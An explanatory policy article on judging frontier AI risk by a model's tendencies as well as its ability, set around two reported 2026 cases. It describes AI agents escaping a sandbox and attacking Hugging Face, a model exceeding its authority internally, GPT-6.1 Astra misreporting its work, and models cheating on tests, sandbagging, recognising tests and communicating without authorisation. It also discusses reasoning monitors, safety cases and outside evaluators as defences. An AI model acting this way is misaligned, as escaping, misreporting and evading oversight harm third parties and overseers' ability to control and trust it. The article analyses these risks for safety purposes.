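Ability is still important because it limits how much damage bad behaviour can do. For unauthorised attacks, roughly:

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance it succeeds × chance nobody stops it × damage

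A model that often tries to escape but can't exploit any vulnerabilities will do little harm of this kind. A developer that can show a model has low ability needs to know less about its tendencies, so ability was a sensible place to start when models were weak. For a model as skilled as Astra, the developer also needs evidence about the other factors that determine expected harm, such as how often the model tries to escape. If a new model is ten times as likely to succeed but tries only a hundredth as often, expected harm falls to a tenth, even though the model's ability rating may rise.

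Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because a model may recognise the test or act differently when given other instructions or tools. Ability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Developers can check a low ability score by giving the model more help and more attempts, but they can't test its behaviour in every situation it will meet.

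OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra seems right, but it is a weak precedent. Outsiders could read the Critical hacking threshold more than a year before Astra reached it, whereas the bar Jain mentioned is much less clear to them. OpenAI could give decisions about behaviour some of the advantages of a threshold by publishing a limit on how often a model may exceed its authority in a stated test. The limit would also need to apply before internal use, because withholding a release doesn't stop a model from misbehaving inside the company, as IM1 did.

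### What other approaches would have caught

Developers have proposed or adopted several other ways to catch dangerous models. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would have worked in the two 2026 cases.

| Approach | Hugging Face attack | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reviews between stages | Probably too late | Yes, before release |
| Safety cases | Possibly, after the warning signs in May | Probably, if the case covered behaviour after release |
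| Embedded outside evaluators | Possibly, with access to the early records | Probably, if they tested for deception |
| Coordinated pacing | Only indirectly | Not by itself |

In the stage reviews OpenAI described on 18 November 2026, reviewers judge whether protections are sufficient for both the model's capabilities and its access. OpenAI also tests "monitorability", or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

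A check before release stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in research, so a review before the next stage might have come too late. But a review of the research environment could have shown that OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these tests.

Those monitors might have made a large difference. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the records through its expanded system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay may overstate how well the system would have done, because OpenAI had already improved its monitors using hindsight from the investigation. The accidental internet access in September was a fairer test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

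Safety cases put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, instead of letting them continue until a test shows danger. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the practices OpenAI published in September include penalising models that try to hack their test environments, keeping tamper-proof records and automatically pausing a run before it causes harm. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because AI models behave in new ways at each level of ability.

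A safety case for the July tests could easily have been wrong, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents still escaped through flaws nobody knew about. But if the case had listed "agents can't reach the internet" as an assumption, the events of late May would have disproved it. OpenAI would then have had a clear reason to stop and revise the case, as long as the team that noticed the problem knew about the assumption.

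OpenAI's September practices cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't necessarily have applied to the tests where the attack happened. They might have helped earlier, since OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to IM1.

**Embedded evaluators** could have provided another way to notice the warning signs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with outside evaluators in November:

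- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.

Depending on the assessment, these evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models. METR and Redwood Research had a much narrower view of the Hugging Face attack, which they reviewed only afterwards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warning signs in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own networks.

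An embedded team might have connected those early signs, because it would have been looking for misbehaviour and had no product to launch. It could also have missed them if nobody was monitoring the relevant tests. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the team would have been useful mainly as a safeguard in case OpenAI had wanted to release the model anyway.

**Coordinated pacing** deals more directly with competition. Rai reports that in September 2026, Altman and Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on pace, and global cooperation. Slower development would have given OpenAI's staff more time to follow up the signs in May, but it wouldn't have added monitors to the July tests or revealed that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work. Pacing mostly makes it easier to act on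 such findings, because a company that delays a model falls less far behind if its rivals have also slowed down.

### Whether these approaches replace thresholds

These approaches make safety less dependent on a single threshold, but to use most of them well, developers still need to judge how capable a model is. Reviewers can't tell whether a sandbox is strong enough without knowing how well the model can hack. OpenAI also still uses capability to decide which models get the strictest monitoring, which it requires whenever Astra uses tools.

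Naming a reference model, as OpenAI does with Sol, makes a rule easier to apply. If a new model beats Sol on every hacking test, OpenAI can apply the rule without deciding what counts as "many hardened systems". The comparison is less clear if the new model does better on some tests and worse on others.

A developer could avoid relying on a threshold by writing a full safety case for every model. This would take a lot of work for models that pose little danger, so developers will probably want a rule for when to require a safety case. Google already uses its critical levels as such a rule. Developers can also set limits on behaviour. For example, OpenAI's training practices recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further work.

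Embedded evaluators can find problems without any threshold, but a published standard makes their findings harder to dismiss. If a company has promised to stop training a model when it reaches a stated capability level, an evaluator can report that the model has reached that level and is still being trained. Without such a promise, the company can treat the finding as one more opinion to consider.

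Companies could coordinate their pace without measuring what their models can do, for instance by agreeing on a minimum time between new models or a limit on computing power. Such rules would be simpler to check, but they would slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones. OpenAI's November proposal for thresholds shared by all developers would avoid some of this delay to harmless models by tying the rules to capability. Developers would have to agree on how to measure capability and who decides that a model has reached the threshold, and each would have a commercial interest in the outcome.
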